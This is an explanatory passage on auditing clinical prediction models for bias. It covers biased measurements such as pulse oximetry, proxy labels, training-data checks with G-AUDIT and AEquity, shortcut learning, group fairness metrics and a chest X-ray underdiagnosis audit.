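A direct physical measurement can also mean different things in different groups. A pulse oximeter, a clip worn on the finger, shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light, and the device can read too high on dark skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with oxygen levels in arterial blood taken at nearly the same time. In one hospital's data, when the oximeter read 92% to 96%, a range that usually reassures staff, the true level was below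 88% in 11.7% of cases among Black patients and 3.6% among White patients.

A model that uses the oximeter reading as an input will underestimate how ill some of these patients are. If the reading is also the label, the audit can't detect the error. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers test oximeters on more people and across a wider range of skin tones. The guidance doesn't correct the readings already in hospital databases. Those databases also rarely record skin tone, so auditors usually have to use race, which matches it only loosely.

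In other cases the instrument is accurate, but a formula applied to its readings creates the difference. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and the usual equation long included an adjustment for Black patients. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* explains that the adjustment made a Black patient's kidneys appear healthier than those of an otherwise similar White patient, which could delay access to a transplant. Lung tests had a similar problem. According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, doctors disproportionately missed lung disease in Black patients, and in 2023 an American Thoracic Society panel advised against considering race when interpreting the results.

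KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions abandoning formulas that use race. A dataset that spans this change may contain two kidney function estimates that differ only because the laboratory switched equations. If the dataset still includes the creatinine levels used to calculate the estimates, auditors can compare those more safely.

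### A procedure for checking the label

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* states the central question: "Is the prediction target an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs?" To answer it, an auditor first writes down what the decision is meant to achieve, then lists the labels that could represent that goal. For a care-management programme, these might be total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. It also helps to note what has to happen before each outcome enters the record. A cost is recorded only if the patient gets treatment, and a diagnosis usually requires a test. If one group is less likely to reach any of these steps, that is a reason to suspect the label. A hospital that buys its model may have to ask the vendor what the label is, ideally before signing the contract. Runquist provides a checklist and sample contract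 clauses for that stage.

The next step is to find a measure of need that comes from a different process than the label does, such as laboratory results when the label is cost. The auditor sorts patients into bands of predicted risk, with the same boundaries for every group, and compares the average need of the groups within each band. If *H* is the measure of need and *R* the predicted risk, the label passes when

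E[*H* | *R* = *r*, group A] = E[*H* | *R* = *r*, group B]

at every level of risk *r*, where E means the average. This is the calibration check from the first section with need in place of the label. The bands have to be narrow. In a band from 10% to 30%, one group's patients might cluster near 10% and the other's near 30%, and they would differ in need even if the label were sound. Bands near the decision threshold deserve the most patients and the closest attention, because a gap there changes who gets help.

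If the groups differ, the auditor can train the same model on each candidate label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and compare which patients each version flags. This shows how much the choice of label changes who is flagged, but not which label is right. The Black share of flagged patients rose from 14.1% with the cost label to 26.7% with the chronic illness label, which is an improvement only if chronic illness is closer than cost to what the programme is for.

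That judgement needs clinicians, who must also decide whether a gap is large enough to matter. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their result on the HbA1c diabetes test was 0.6 percentage points higher. A layperson would struggle to tell how serious these differences are, but Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier clinical research to convert them into differences in the risk of death of 7.6% and 30% respectively. Clinicians can also read a sample of full records from the same risk band, with race removed, and judge which patients need the programme more.

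### When the independent measure is biased too

The procedure relies on the measure of need instead of the label, and that measure may also be flawed. The count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and laboratory values exist only for people who had blood taken. HbA1c levels also vary between ethnic groups, so part of the 0.6-point gap may not reflect worse diabetes.

The effect of a recording error on an audit's conclusion depends on the error's likely direction. If doctors under-record illness among Black patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile was wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8, and the study's conclusion stands. The same error is far more dangerous when an audit finds no gap, because it may be hiding one. Suppose that two groups both average 4.0 recorded conditions at the same predicted risk, but the records capture only 80% of the conditions in one of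 them. Patients in that group really average 5.0 conditions, so the label should have failed the audit.

Using several measures with different weaknesses reduces this risk. The case against the cost label is strong partly because diagnoses, blood pressure and blood tests all agreed, and separate faults in each are unlikely to have produced the whole pattern. Measures that all depend on access to care offer less protection, because a patient who never reaches a clinic is missing from all of them. Where no label is credible, Matos and colleagues recommend fairness metrics that do not use labels, though these can't show whether the model missed people who were ill.

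## Auditing the training data before a model is built

After settling on the groups and the label, an auditor can examine the training data, starting with simple counts by group. Two newer methods can follow. G-AUDIT looks for features of the data that a model could rely on instead of signs of disease, and AEquity estimates how hard it is for a model to learn from each group's data.

### Head counts, label rates and missing values

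Counting the patients in each group can reveal some problems in training data. According to the Spanish journalists' investigation *¿Lunar o cáncer?* (Civio, 2025), the Basque Country was preparing to introduce Quantus Skin, a skin-cancer algorithm, after an investment of €1.6 million. The algorithm got one in three melanomas wrong, and its developers had trained it only on data from White patients. A count by skin colour would have revealed the omission before training began.

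The auditor should compare each group's share of the training data with its share of the patients the model will serve, who may differ from the national population. For example, *A generative approach for semantic auditing of electronic health records* reports automatic checks on All of Us, the US research programme, which flagged the shares of women and of usually under-represented groups as higher than in the general population. The flags were correct, but the programme deliberately recruits more people from these groups.

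An invented dataset of 10,000 records shows how head counts, label rates and missing values interact.

| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the patients the model will serve | 70% | 30% |
| Records in the dataset | 8,000 (80%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Records with the label "ill" | 800 (10%) | 100 (5%) |
| Records without a blood test result | 800 (10%) | 800 (40%) |
| Records left if incomplete ones are dropped | 7,200 (86%) | 1,200 (14%) |

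Group F is under-represented overall, and the shortage is worse among ill patients, with only 100 for the model to learn from. The group's lower label rate may reflect a real difference in illness, or it may come from selective testing. The missing blood tests make selective testing more plausible.

Developers can handle missing values in several ways, each of which affects group F more than other patients. Dropping incomplete records cuts the group's share of the dataset from 20% to 14%. Filling the gaps with the average result makes 40% of its patients look average on that test. Adding a marker for "no result" keeps the information, but the model can then learn from whether a doctor ordered the test, and ordering habits may differ at the next hospital.

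### When a head count predicts performance

In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) measured how much a group's representation in the training data affects a detector's performance on that group. An anomaly detector learns what healthy X-rays look like and gives a high score to any image that looks different. If it was trained on few X-rays of healthy women, it may give healthy women high scores and so raise false alarms.

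The researchers used three large collections of chest X-rays. They varied one group's share of the training images from 0% to 100% while keeping the total constant, and repeated each experiment ten times. To measure performance on each group, they used a variant of AUROC that combines the true-positive rate for all patients with the false-positive rate for that group alone. Ordinary AUROC, calculated within one group, did not show the effect because it doesn't change when every score in the group rises together.

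A group's score rose in a nearly straight line with its share of the training data. The correlation averaged 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race. White patients were the exception, with a correlation of only 0.40. If the figure for race is a simple average of the two groups studied, the correlation for Black patients was about 0.97. The researchers could therefore train one model at each extreme of a group's share, draw a line between the two results, and predict the group's score at any share in between with an average error of about 0.006 or less.

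A correlation of 0.98 means that the points lie close to a line, but that line can be shallow. Increasing a group's share of the training images from 0% to 100% raised its score by only about 0.05 for men and 0.09 for women. In one collection, a model trained on equal numbers of men and women still scored 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women, a gap larger than either increase. The fairest results came from training sets that were 70% women in one collection, 80% in another and 100% in the third.

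An auditor can therefore use a head count to predict how a model's performance on a group will change as the group's share of the training data changes, at least for this type of model, but not whether the model will perform equally well on two groups. Meissen and colleagues suggest that some groups are harder for the models to learn, and mention labelling errors as another possible cause of unequal performance. Models trained on disease labels may respond differently to changes in representation, because they learn to separate ill from healthy patients instead of learning what is normal.

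### Shortcuts

A model can learn shortcuts even from a dataset with the right number of patients from every group. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset without being medically relevant. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents software for finding shortcuts, gives the example of models that recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain. Doctors insert the drain as a treatment, so a model that relies on it will do worst on patients not yet treated. In another case, the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures perfectly.

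A shortcut can also lead to needless treatment. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that learned to associate doctors' pen marks on the skin with cancer. The model produced 40% more false positives on images with these marks.

Models can pick up information that no doctor would look for in an image. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which models "predicted" from knee X-rays whether patients abstained from beer. Knees don't show whether someone drinks beer, so the models presumably used traces of something else, such as the clinic or the patient's background.

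In 2022, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues showed that models can identify patients' race from X-rays and other medical images with a high AUROC, although nobody expected the images to contain that information. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) cite this finding as a reason to test whether a model can detect an attribute instead of relying on human judgement. The finding also means that leaving race out of the inputs doesn't stop a model from using it.

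However, a diagnostic model that can read race won't necessarily use it. Race is useful to the model only if it helps predict the label in the training data. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* examined a similar link between age and fluid around the lungs. In the original chest X-rays, patients with fluid were on average three years older than those without. The researchers removed images until the difference was 11 years, and models trained on the altered data encoded age more strongly.

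### How G-AUDIT measures the risk of a shortcut

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, which combines these two conditions. The team developed it at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration as a successor to Data AUDIT, which worked only on images. For every recorded attribute, G-AUDIT measures utility, meaning how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, meaning how well a model can infer the attribute from the inputs. The attributes can describe the patient or how the data were collected, such as the camera used or the year.

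Utility is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label *Y*:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the attribute, and H(*Y* | *A*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a label with two values, one of which has probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

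It is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty.

Suppose that two clinics contribute equal numbers of skin images. At the first, a specialist cancer clinic, 70% of the lesions are malignant, while at the second, a general practice, 30% are. Overall, half the lesions are malignant, so H(*Y*) is 1 bit. Both clinics have a 70/30 split, so the entropy falls to 0.88 bits once we know which clinic an image came from. The utility of the clinic is therefore 1 − 0.88, or 0.12 bits.

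Even with a utility this small, a model that recognised only the clinic, and called every lesion from the first one malignant, would be right 70% of the time. If the two clinics had equal malignancy rates, knowing the clinic would not help and the utility would be zero. Drenkow and colleagues normalised their utilities and adjusted them for the association that chance alone would produce, so the reported values are not in bits.

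To measure detectability, the auditor trains a second model to predict the attribute from the inputs, for example the clinic from the image. G-AUDIT uses cross-validation, which splits the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and predicts the attribute in the remaining part. It repeats this until every image has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the predicted and recorded attribute, again normalised and adjusted for chance.

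Attributes that score high on both measures are the most likely shortcuts. An attribute such as the clinic is harmless despite high utility if nothing in the image reveals it, and a visible difference between cameras does not help the model if the proportion of cancers is the same for every camera.

### When to take the label into account

A model can seem to detect the clinic when it is detecting only the cancer. In the two-clinic example, a model that recognises cancer perfectly but can't detect any trace of the clinic could predict "first clinic" for every malignant lesion and "second clinic" for every benign one, and it would be right 70% of the time.

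Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this with an "invisible artifact". They left the images unchanged but recorded an imaginary flaw in some of them, more often when the lesion was malignant. When the association was strong enough, models predicted the flaw well above chance.

The remedy is to condition on the label, here by predicting the attribute separately for malignant and benign lesions. Recognising cancer no longer helps the prediction within either group. After this correction, the measured detectability of the imaginary flaw was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could still detect a real flaw, random noise too faint for people to see, except when it was so weak that an uncorrected model did little better than chance.

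Conditioning on the label is right when the disease causes the appearance of the data, as a tumour does in a photograph. It is wrong when the inputs describe causes of the label, such as a patient's condition on arrival in intensive care when the label is death. Drenkow and colleagues illustrate this with wounds and disease, two unrelated causes of death. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, because their deaths must have had another cause. Looking only at patients who died therefore creates a link between wounds and disease that doesn't exist among patients as a whole. In such cases, the auditor should measure detectability on all patients together.

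### Using a planted mark to estimate the damage

Utility and detectability rank the attributes within a dataset, but neither measures how much an attribute could affect a model's accuracy. G-AUDIT has an optional step to measure this with a planted artefact, such as a small watermark in a fixed position.

In a dataset with equal numbers of malignant and benign images, the auditor could start by putting the mark on every malignant image and no benign one, which gives the mark a utility of 1. Adding or removing the mark on randomly chosen images weakens its association with malignancy. When the mark is wrong on 30% of all images, its utility is 0.12, the same as the clinic's.

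The auditor trains a diagnostic model at each level of utility and tests each model twice. In the first test set, the mark has the same association with cancer as in training. In the second, the association is fully reversed, so every benign image has the mark and no malignant image does. The difference in AUROC between the two tests is the worst-case loss for an attribute with that utility. In a similar earlier experiment by Pavlak and colleagues, models trained with a strongly associated flaw did worse than chance on images where the association was reversed.

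This is only an approximate upper limit. The planted mark is always visible, and few hospitals will exactly reverse the pattern in the training data, so the real loss from one attribute should usually be smaller. But the test uses only one mark at a time, and a model can combine several real shortcuts, so the total loss could be larger.

### What G-AUDIT found

Drenkow and colleagues first applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images. The label was whether the lesion was malignant.

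| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions were the most likely shortcuts. A photograph's height is unrelated to cancer, but it can reveal the type of camera or the clinic. The original height remained detectable even after the researchers cropped and resized every image to the same dimensions. When the planted mark had the same utility as these attributes, the worst-case AUROC loss was about 0.2. In a balanced dataset, a utility of 0.05 corresponds to a mark that agrees with the diagnosis in only about 63% of images, so even a weak association can considerably lower a model's AUROC if the association is reversed at a hospital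 that later uses the model.

A utility of zero for skin colour means that, in these data, a patient's skin colour gives no information about whether the lesion is malignant. A model trained on the images may still be less accurate on one skin colour than another. For example, a dataset with 5,000 images of light skin and 50 of dark skin would also give a utility of zero if the malignancy rates were equal, but a model trained on it might miss most cancers on dark skin.

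Utility can also be close to zero when the label rates differ between groups. Suppose that 99% of the images show light skin and 30% of those lesions are malignant, while 1% show dark skin and 60% of those are malignant. Malignancy is twice as common in the dark-skin group, but the utility is only about 0.003 bits because mutual information weights each group by its size. G-AUDIT can therefore miss the small groups that a fairness audit is meant to check, so the auditor still needs the table of label rates. The researchers also excluded images with any missing attribute, so their results may not hold for patients with incomplete records.

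Results from one dataset also don't carry over to another. Pavlak and colleagues examined HAM10000, a smaller collection of skin images from two sites, and were most concerned about the source of the image. Skin colour came second, ahead of rulers and pen marks.

The second test of G-AUDIT used 5,201 passages from medical records at Johns Hopkins. Models had to recognise language that stigmatises patients, such as wording that casts doubt on their honesty. In two of the three tasks, clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. Race and sex may still be relevant, because specialty can be a proxy for both. The obstetrics patients were all female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

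The researchers used 34,386 intensive care records to predict deaths. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature reading. In the worst case, some attributes could lower a typical model's AUROC by up to 0.2. The detectability scores closely matched how strongly a trained mortality model had encoded each attribute, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.92 depending on the type of prediction model.

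G-AUDIT has since appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, as ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported in July. The Jerusalem Post's August account lists the same main risks as the 2025 text: height, width and year for the skin images, and specialty for the medical records.

### How AEquity compares groups

AEquity estimates how many examples a model needs to learn each group, rather than searching for particular shortcuts. Gulamali and colleagues designed it to work on a small sample, so developers can use it while they can still change the label or collect different data.

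AEquity starts with equal numbers of records or images from each group. An existing model converts each one into a list of numbers, and a small network called an autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct those numbers. Its errors shrink as it receives more examples. AEquity plots this learning curve for each group and uses its curvature to calculate a value called AEq. This value is the base-2 logarithm of an estimated sample size, so an increase of 1 doubles the estimate. A higher AEq means the group is harder to learn and needs more or better data.

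A value on its own means little, because it depends on the model and the task. The auditor compares groups with the same label, then calculates another value for the groups combined.

| Pattern | Likely problem | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The groups have different values for the same label | Label bias: the label may describe different kinds of patients in each group | Choose the label with the smallest difference |
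| The combined value is no higher than that of the over-represented group | Sampling bias: the dataset has too few patients from one group | Collect equal numbers from each group |
| The combined value is above both groups' values, or close to the higher one | Complexity bias: one group is more varied or follows different patterns | Collect more data from the disadvantaged group |

If two groups follow the same patterns, combining their data gives the model more examples of what it is already learning. If their patterns differ, the combined data are harder to learn, and equal numbers from each group may not be enough.

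### Testing AEquity on costs and X-rays

Gulamali and colleagues tested the label check on data from Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the cost-predicting algorithm, using only 1,024 patients. Among patients with high predicted total costs, the AEq values for Black and White patients differed by 0.47 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.52), which means that one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions, the interval for the difference was −0.04 to 0.16. That interval includes zero, which alone wouldn't show that the difference was smaller, but it also lies entirely below the interval for costs.

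AEquity thus selected the label that the earlier study had favoured, but the researchers knew the answer in advance. Among low-risk patients, the groups also differed significantly on all three labels tested, including chronic conditions. AEq shows whether patients with a given label are similarly hard to learn in both groups, not how great their need is. That similarity could exist even if the label were equally poor for everyone, so an auditor still has to compare the label with an independent measure of illness.

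For chest X-rays, the researchers used AEq values from a small sample to decide which patients' images to add to the training data. They report that this reduced the AUROC gap between Black and White patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. The AUROCs for each group show that the gap narrowed in different ways.

| Finding | White patients, before and after | Black patients, before and after | Reported reduction in the gap |
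|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.69 | 91% |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.79 | 60% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.64 | 60% |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 29% |

For atelectasis, the model improved for Black patients without getting worse for White patients. For oedema, it improved for both groups, and the remaining gap changed direction. The pneumonia gap narrowed because the model got worse for White patients, and for consolidation it got worse for everyone. A developer who saw only the last column would count all four as successes.

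The changes were much smaller with a stronger model, a vision transformer. For four of the nine findings, AEquity recommended the existing mix of patients, so the results stayed the same. The largest gain for Black patients was in pneumonia, where AUROC rose from 0.771 to 0.784. For atelectasis and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), AUROC fell slightly in both groups.

The percentage reduction in a gap can also depend on how the researchers express the gap. For Black patients on Medicaid compared with White patients, they report a 33% reduction in the false-negative rate gap but only 14% in the true-positive rate gap. The two rates add up to 100%, so the gap in percentage points is the same for both. The reductions can differ only if the researchers measured each gap relative to something else, such as the size of the rate.

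The third test used a US health survey of 47,261 people to predict deaths. The difference in AEq between Black and White participants was smaller for death within five years than for death within one. The researchers diagnosed complexity bias in the five-year data because AEq was higher for the combined data than for either group alone. However, they report 7.00 for both the combined data and White participants, and 6.6 for Black participants. These figures are inconsistent with that comparison and with the reported difference of 0.60 between the groups. A value of 6.0 for White participants would fit everything else, so the 7.00 is probably a misprint. Choosing the five-year label and adding more data from Black participants reduced the performance gap by up to 80%.

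### What an auditor still has to decide

Both methods depend on recorded attributes. G-AUDIT can't rank the camera used if nobody recorded it, although image height may be a clue to it, and AEquity can't compare groups that the records don't distinguish. If the records put patients in the wrong group, the error carries into both methods' results. An attribute with low detectability may still be detectable, because a stronger model might find a trace that the first one missed. In the intensive-care data, the scores varied between types of model, and Drenkow and colleagues recommend using several types.

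Neither method can distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate cause. Age had a utility of 0.035 in the skin data, but older people have a higher risk of skin cancer, so a dermatologist would want a model to use it. Ventilator use in intensive care is harder to classify. It indicates that a patient is very ill, but it also reflects a doctor's decision, and another hospital may ventilate patients at a different stage. AEquity has the same limitation, as Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge, because it can't pinpoint why one group is harder to learn. A higher value might come from real biological variety, poor images or inconsistent labels, and more data would help least with inconsistent labels.

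The evidence for both methods comes mainly from the teams that developed them. It is strongest where the researchers introduced a flaw themselves, because they knew what the method should find. In the real datasets, G-AUDIT identified attributes that a model could exploit, but the worst-case loss indicates a risk and does not measure harm to patients.

To find out whether a flagged attribute matters, developers need a trained model and suitable test data. In the two-clinic example, they could test the model on images from a third clinic with a different camera and cancer rate. They could also compare its errors between the two original clinics, looking at malignant and benign lesions separately. If it misses more cancers at the general practice and raises more false alarms at the specialist clinic, it has probably learned to recognise the clinic.

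## Computing fairness metrics on a model's predictions

An auditor can compare a trained model's predictions for test patients across groups. The auditor needs each patient's group, predicted risk *R* and flag *D*, which is 1 if the risk reaches the decision threshold and 0 otherwise. Most metrics also require the label *Y*, which is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if well. Matos and colleagues found 63 fairness metrics in the literature on clinical prediction models, but many are variations on a few basic comparisons.

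### Metrics that ignore the label

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(*D* = 1 | group A) = P(*D* = 1 | group B)

In the two-group example from the first section, the selection rates are 24% and 17%, a gap of 7 percentage points. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher, often called disparate impact, is 0.71. This is below 0.8, the threshold auditors often use, which comes from a rule of thumb in US employment practice known as the four-fifths rule.

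Demographic parity needs no labels, so an auditor can check it as soon as the model starts running, and faulty labels can't distort the calculation. Matos and colleagues suggest that such a metric might have exposed the bias in the cost-predicting algorithm earlier. That seems doubtful, because the algorithm's selection rates made it look favourable to Black patients, and demographic parity doesn't account for how ill they were.

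The metric also penalises accurate models when a disease is more common in one group. In the example, 20% of group A and 10% of group B are ill. A perfect model would flag exactly those patients and have a ratio of 0.5, worse than the real model's 0.71. Conversely, a developer could achieve parity by flagging 70 more people in group B at random. Equal selection rates at one threshold also don't guarantee equal rates at another.

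Conditional demographic parity compares selection rates among patients who share a medically relevant characteristic *Z*:

P(*D* = 1 | *Z* = *z*, group A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Z* = *z*, group B)

Suppose that 40% of group A and 20% of group B have a chronic disease, and that in both groups the model flags 45% of patients with the disease and 10% of the rest. The overall selection rates are then 24% and 17%, as before, but the gap disappears when the auditor compares patients with the same disease status. This explanation depends on accurate records of *Z*. If doctors miss the disease more often in group B, the comparison counts those missed diagnoses as a legitimate reason for flagging fewer people.

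### Metrics that compare flags with labels

Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, group A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, group B)

Equalised odds adds a second condition, equal false-positive rates:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, group A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, group B)

Predictive parity reverses the question and requires equal positive predictive values:

P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, group A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, group B)

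| Rate | Group A | Group B | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 240/1,000 = 24% | 170/1,000 = 17% | Demographic parity | Fails |
| True-positive rate | 160/200 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% | Equal opportunity | Passes |
| False-positive rate | 80/800 = 10% | 90/900 = 10% | Equalised odds, with the row above | Passes |
| Positive predictive value | 160/240 = 67% | 80/170 = 47% | Predictive parity | Fails |

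The same model therefore passes equalised odds but fails demographic parity and predictive parity. It detects the same share of ill patients in both groups, but group B has half as many ill patients and more well patients who can be wrongly flagged. A flagged patient in group B is more likely to be well than ill. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are well, is instead higher in group B, at 98% compared with 95% in group A.

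A lower true-positive rate for one group means that the model misses a larger share of that group's ill patients, and a higher false-positive rate means that more of its well patients get needless tests. A lower positive predictive value means that a smaller share of the group's flags are correct. Gao and colleagues warn that if most of a group's flags are false alarms, clinicians may start to disregard them and overlook the correct ones too.

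All of these metrics rely on the label, so faults in the label affect them too, as with groups C and D. They also measure only whether the model performs equally across groups, not how well it performs. A model that flags nobody has a true-positive rate of 0% in every group and satisfies equalised odds, so the auditor has to report the rates as well as the gap.

Combining several rates in one number creates further problems. The average odds difference is the mean of the gap in true-positive rates and the gap in false-positive rates. If the true-positive rate is 10 points lower in group B and the false-positive rate 10 points higher, the two gaps cancel and the result is zero, although the model is worse for group B in both respects. The F1 score, which combines the true-positive rate and the positive predictive value, is

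F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. It is 0.73 for group A and 0.59 for group B. The whole difference comes from prevalence, because the model has the same true-positive and false-positive rates in both.

### Metrics on predicted risks

An auditor can avoid depending on a single threshold by comparing AUROC and calibration across groups.

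For one group, the formula for AUROC is

AUROC = P(*R*ᵢ > *R*ⱼ | *Y*ᵢ = 1, *Y*ⱼ = 0)

where *i* and *j* are randomly chosen members of that group, and ties count as half. A lower value means that the model separates the group's ill and well patients less clearly. This need not be a fault in the model. If age is a strong predictor of a disease, a model can easily rank an 80-year-old above a 30-year-old, but this doesn't help it rank patients within a group of 80-year-olds.

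As the ADNEX example showed, a model can have equal AUROCs across groups even when its predicted risks are wrong, because AUROC depends only on the order of the risks. If a software error halved every predicted risk in group B, the group's AUROC would stay the same, but a patient whose true risk is 16% could get a prediction of 8%, below a 10% threshold for treatment.

Calibration would reveal the error. A model is calibrated for a group if

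P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, group) = *r*

at every predicted risk *r*. Gao and colleagues distinguish this from a weaker condition, called test fairness, which requires only that a given prediction means the same in both groups. If 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% are ill in each group, the model passes the weaker test but underestimates everyone's risk.

The auditor needs a separate calibration plot for each group because errors in different groups can cancel. If equal numbers of patients from two groups have a predicted risk of 20%, but 25% are ill in one group and 15% in the other, a combined plot would show 20% ill, which is on the diagonal. Errors can also cancel within a group. If a model predicts 5% for half of a group and 15% for the other half, but 10% of each half is ill, the average prediction is correct. A 10% threshold would still treat the two halves differently,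 although they are equally likely to be ill. A plot shows where the errors are and in which direction. This is especially useful near risks that trigger treatment, such as the 7.5% and 20% cut-offs that Matos and colleagues cite from guidelines on cardiovascular disease.

The usual single-number summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts patients into bands of predicted risk and averages the absolute difference between predicted and observed risk across the bands. The result depends on how the auditor draws the bands and, as Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn in *meval*, on the size of the group. If everyone in a band has a true risk of 20%, the observed frequency will differ from 20% by chance, on average by about 10 percentage points in a band of 10 patients but only about 1 point in a band of 1,000. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore seem badly calibrated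 for a small group. Sutariya and Petersen provide a version that corrects for this.

### Individual and counterfactual fairness

Group metrics are averages, so they can be equal while the model treats some members of a group badly. In *Fairness through awareness* (2012), Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar predictions. One way to write this is

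*d*(*R*ᵢ, *R*ⱼ) ≤ *d*′(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ)

where *X* is everything the model knows about a patient, *d* measures the difference between two predictions, and *d*′ measures the difference between two patients. The first is easy to define, for example as the difference between two predicted risks. The second requires someone to decide how a 20-year difference in age compares with a difference in blood pressure, and whether race should count at all. Much of the disagreement about fairness is therefore hidden in the choice of *d*′, and medicine has no agreed standard for it.

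Counterfactual fairness, from Kusner and colleagues (2017), compares a patient's prediction with the one the same patient would have received with a different sensitive attribute. If *G* is the attribute and *D*₍g₎ the flag that the patient would receive if it had the value *g*, the condition is

P(*D*₍g₎ = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*) = P(*D*₍g′₎ = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*)

for every other value *g*′. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts readmission to hospital from earlier emergency visits. Frail patients make more of these visits, but so do poorer patients who lack a regular doctor. A poor patient may therefore receive a higher predicted risk than an equally frail rich one, which is unfair by this definition.

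To test for this, the auditor has to estimate how many emergency visits the same patient would have made with a higher income. Changing only the income field in the patient's record would not work, because the extra visits would remain and a model that didn't use income as an input would pass automatically. The estimate requires a causal model of how income, frailty and visits are related, but frailty is unrecorded in this example, and hospital data generally can't confirm that the causal model is right.

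These difficulties largely explain why clinical audits seldom use either definition. Matos and colleagues found 63 metrics, of which only 2 concern individuals, and their review excluded metrics that require counterfactual predictions. Gao and colleagues suggest that individual fairness could take priority in matching scarce donor organs, where patients with similar clinical profiles compete for the same treatment.

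### An audit of chest X-ray models

A well-known audit shows how much the choice of metric matters. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined models that detect disease in chest X-rays. They were concerned about triage, where a patient whom the model wrongly labels healthy would wait longer to see a doctor.

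The researchers used three public collections from US hospitals: MIMIC-CXR (371,858 images from 65,079 patients), CheXpert (223,648 images from 64,740 patients) and ChestX-ray14 (112,120 images from 30,805 patients). They trained the same type of neural network on each collection and on all three combined, repeating the training five times with different random starting points and averaging the results. All three collections recorded age and sex, but race and insurance were available only for MIMIC-CXR.

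The audit focused on the label "no finding", which means that an image shows none of the listed diseases. Its main metric was the underdiagnosis rate:

P(model predicts "no finding" | image shows disease, group)

The paper calls this a false-positive rate because "no finding" is the positive result, but the false positives are patients whose disease the model missed. The researchers used one threshold for all groups, chosen to maximise the F1 score.

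In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. It was highest for patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid, and higher for Hispanic women than for White women. The rate was also higher for women and younger patients in CheXpert and the combined data. In ChestX-ray14, however, it was higher for men than for women, and the age group with the highest rate was patients over 80. Very few patients in that test set were over 80, and the images came from a research hospital that selects patients for the diseases it studies.

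The published text doesn't give the rates for each group, but in a later re-analysis, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) report that underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR differed by 12.2 points between groups defined by both race and sex. They calculated that chance would produce a gap of about 1.7 points, or 3.6 after allowing for several images of the same patient. This check was useful because the original confidence intervals came from retraining the model and testing it on the same patients, which left out the uncertainty from the choice of test patients.

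Groups in which the models missed disease more often generally had fewer false alarms. Random errors should have raised both rates, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were selectively labeling these patients as healthy.

Part of the result reversed when the metric was how often a "no finding" prediction was wrong, which corresponds to predictive parity. These predictions were wrong less often for women than for men, and less often for younger people than for older people, so the model performed better by this measure for groups that it had underdiagnosed. Disease was much rarer among the youngest patients, which made a "no finding" prediction more likely to be right.

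### Objections to the X-ray audit

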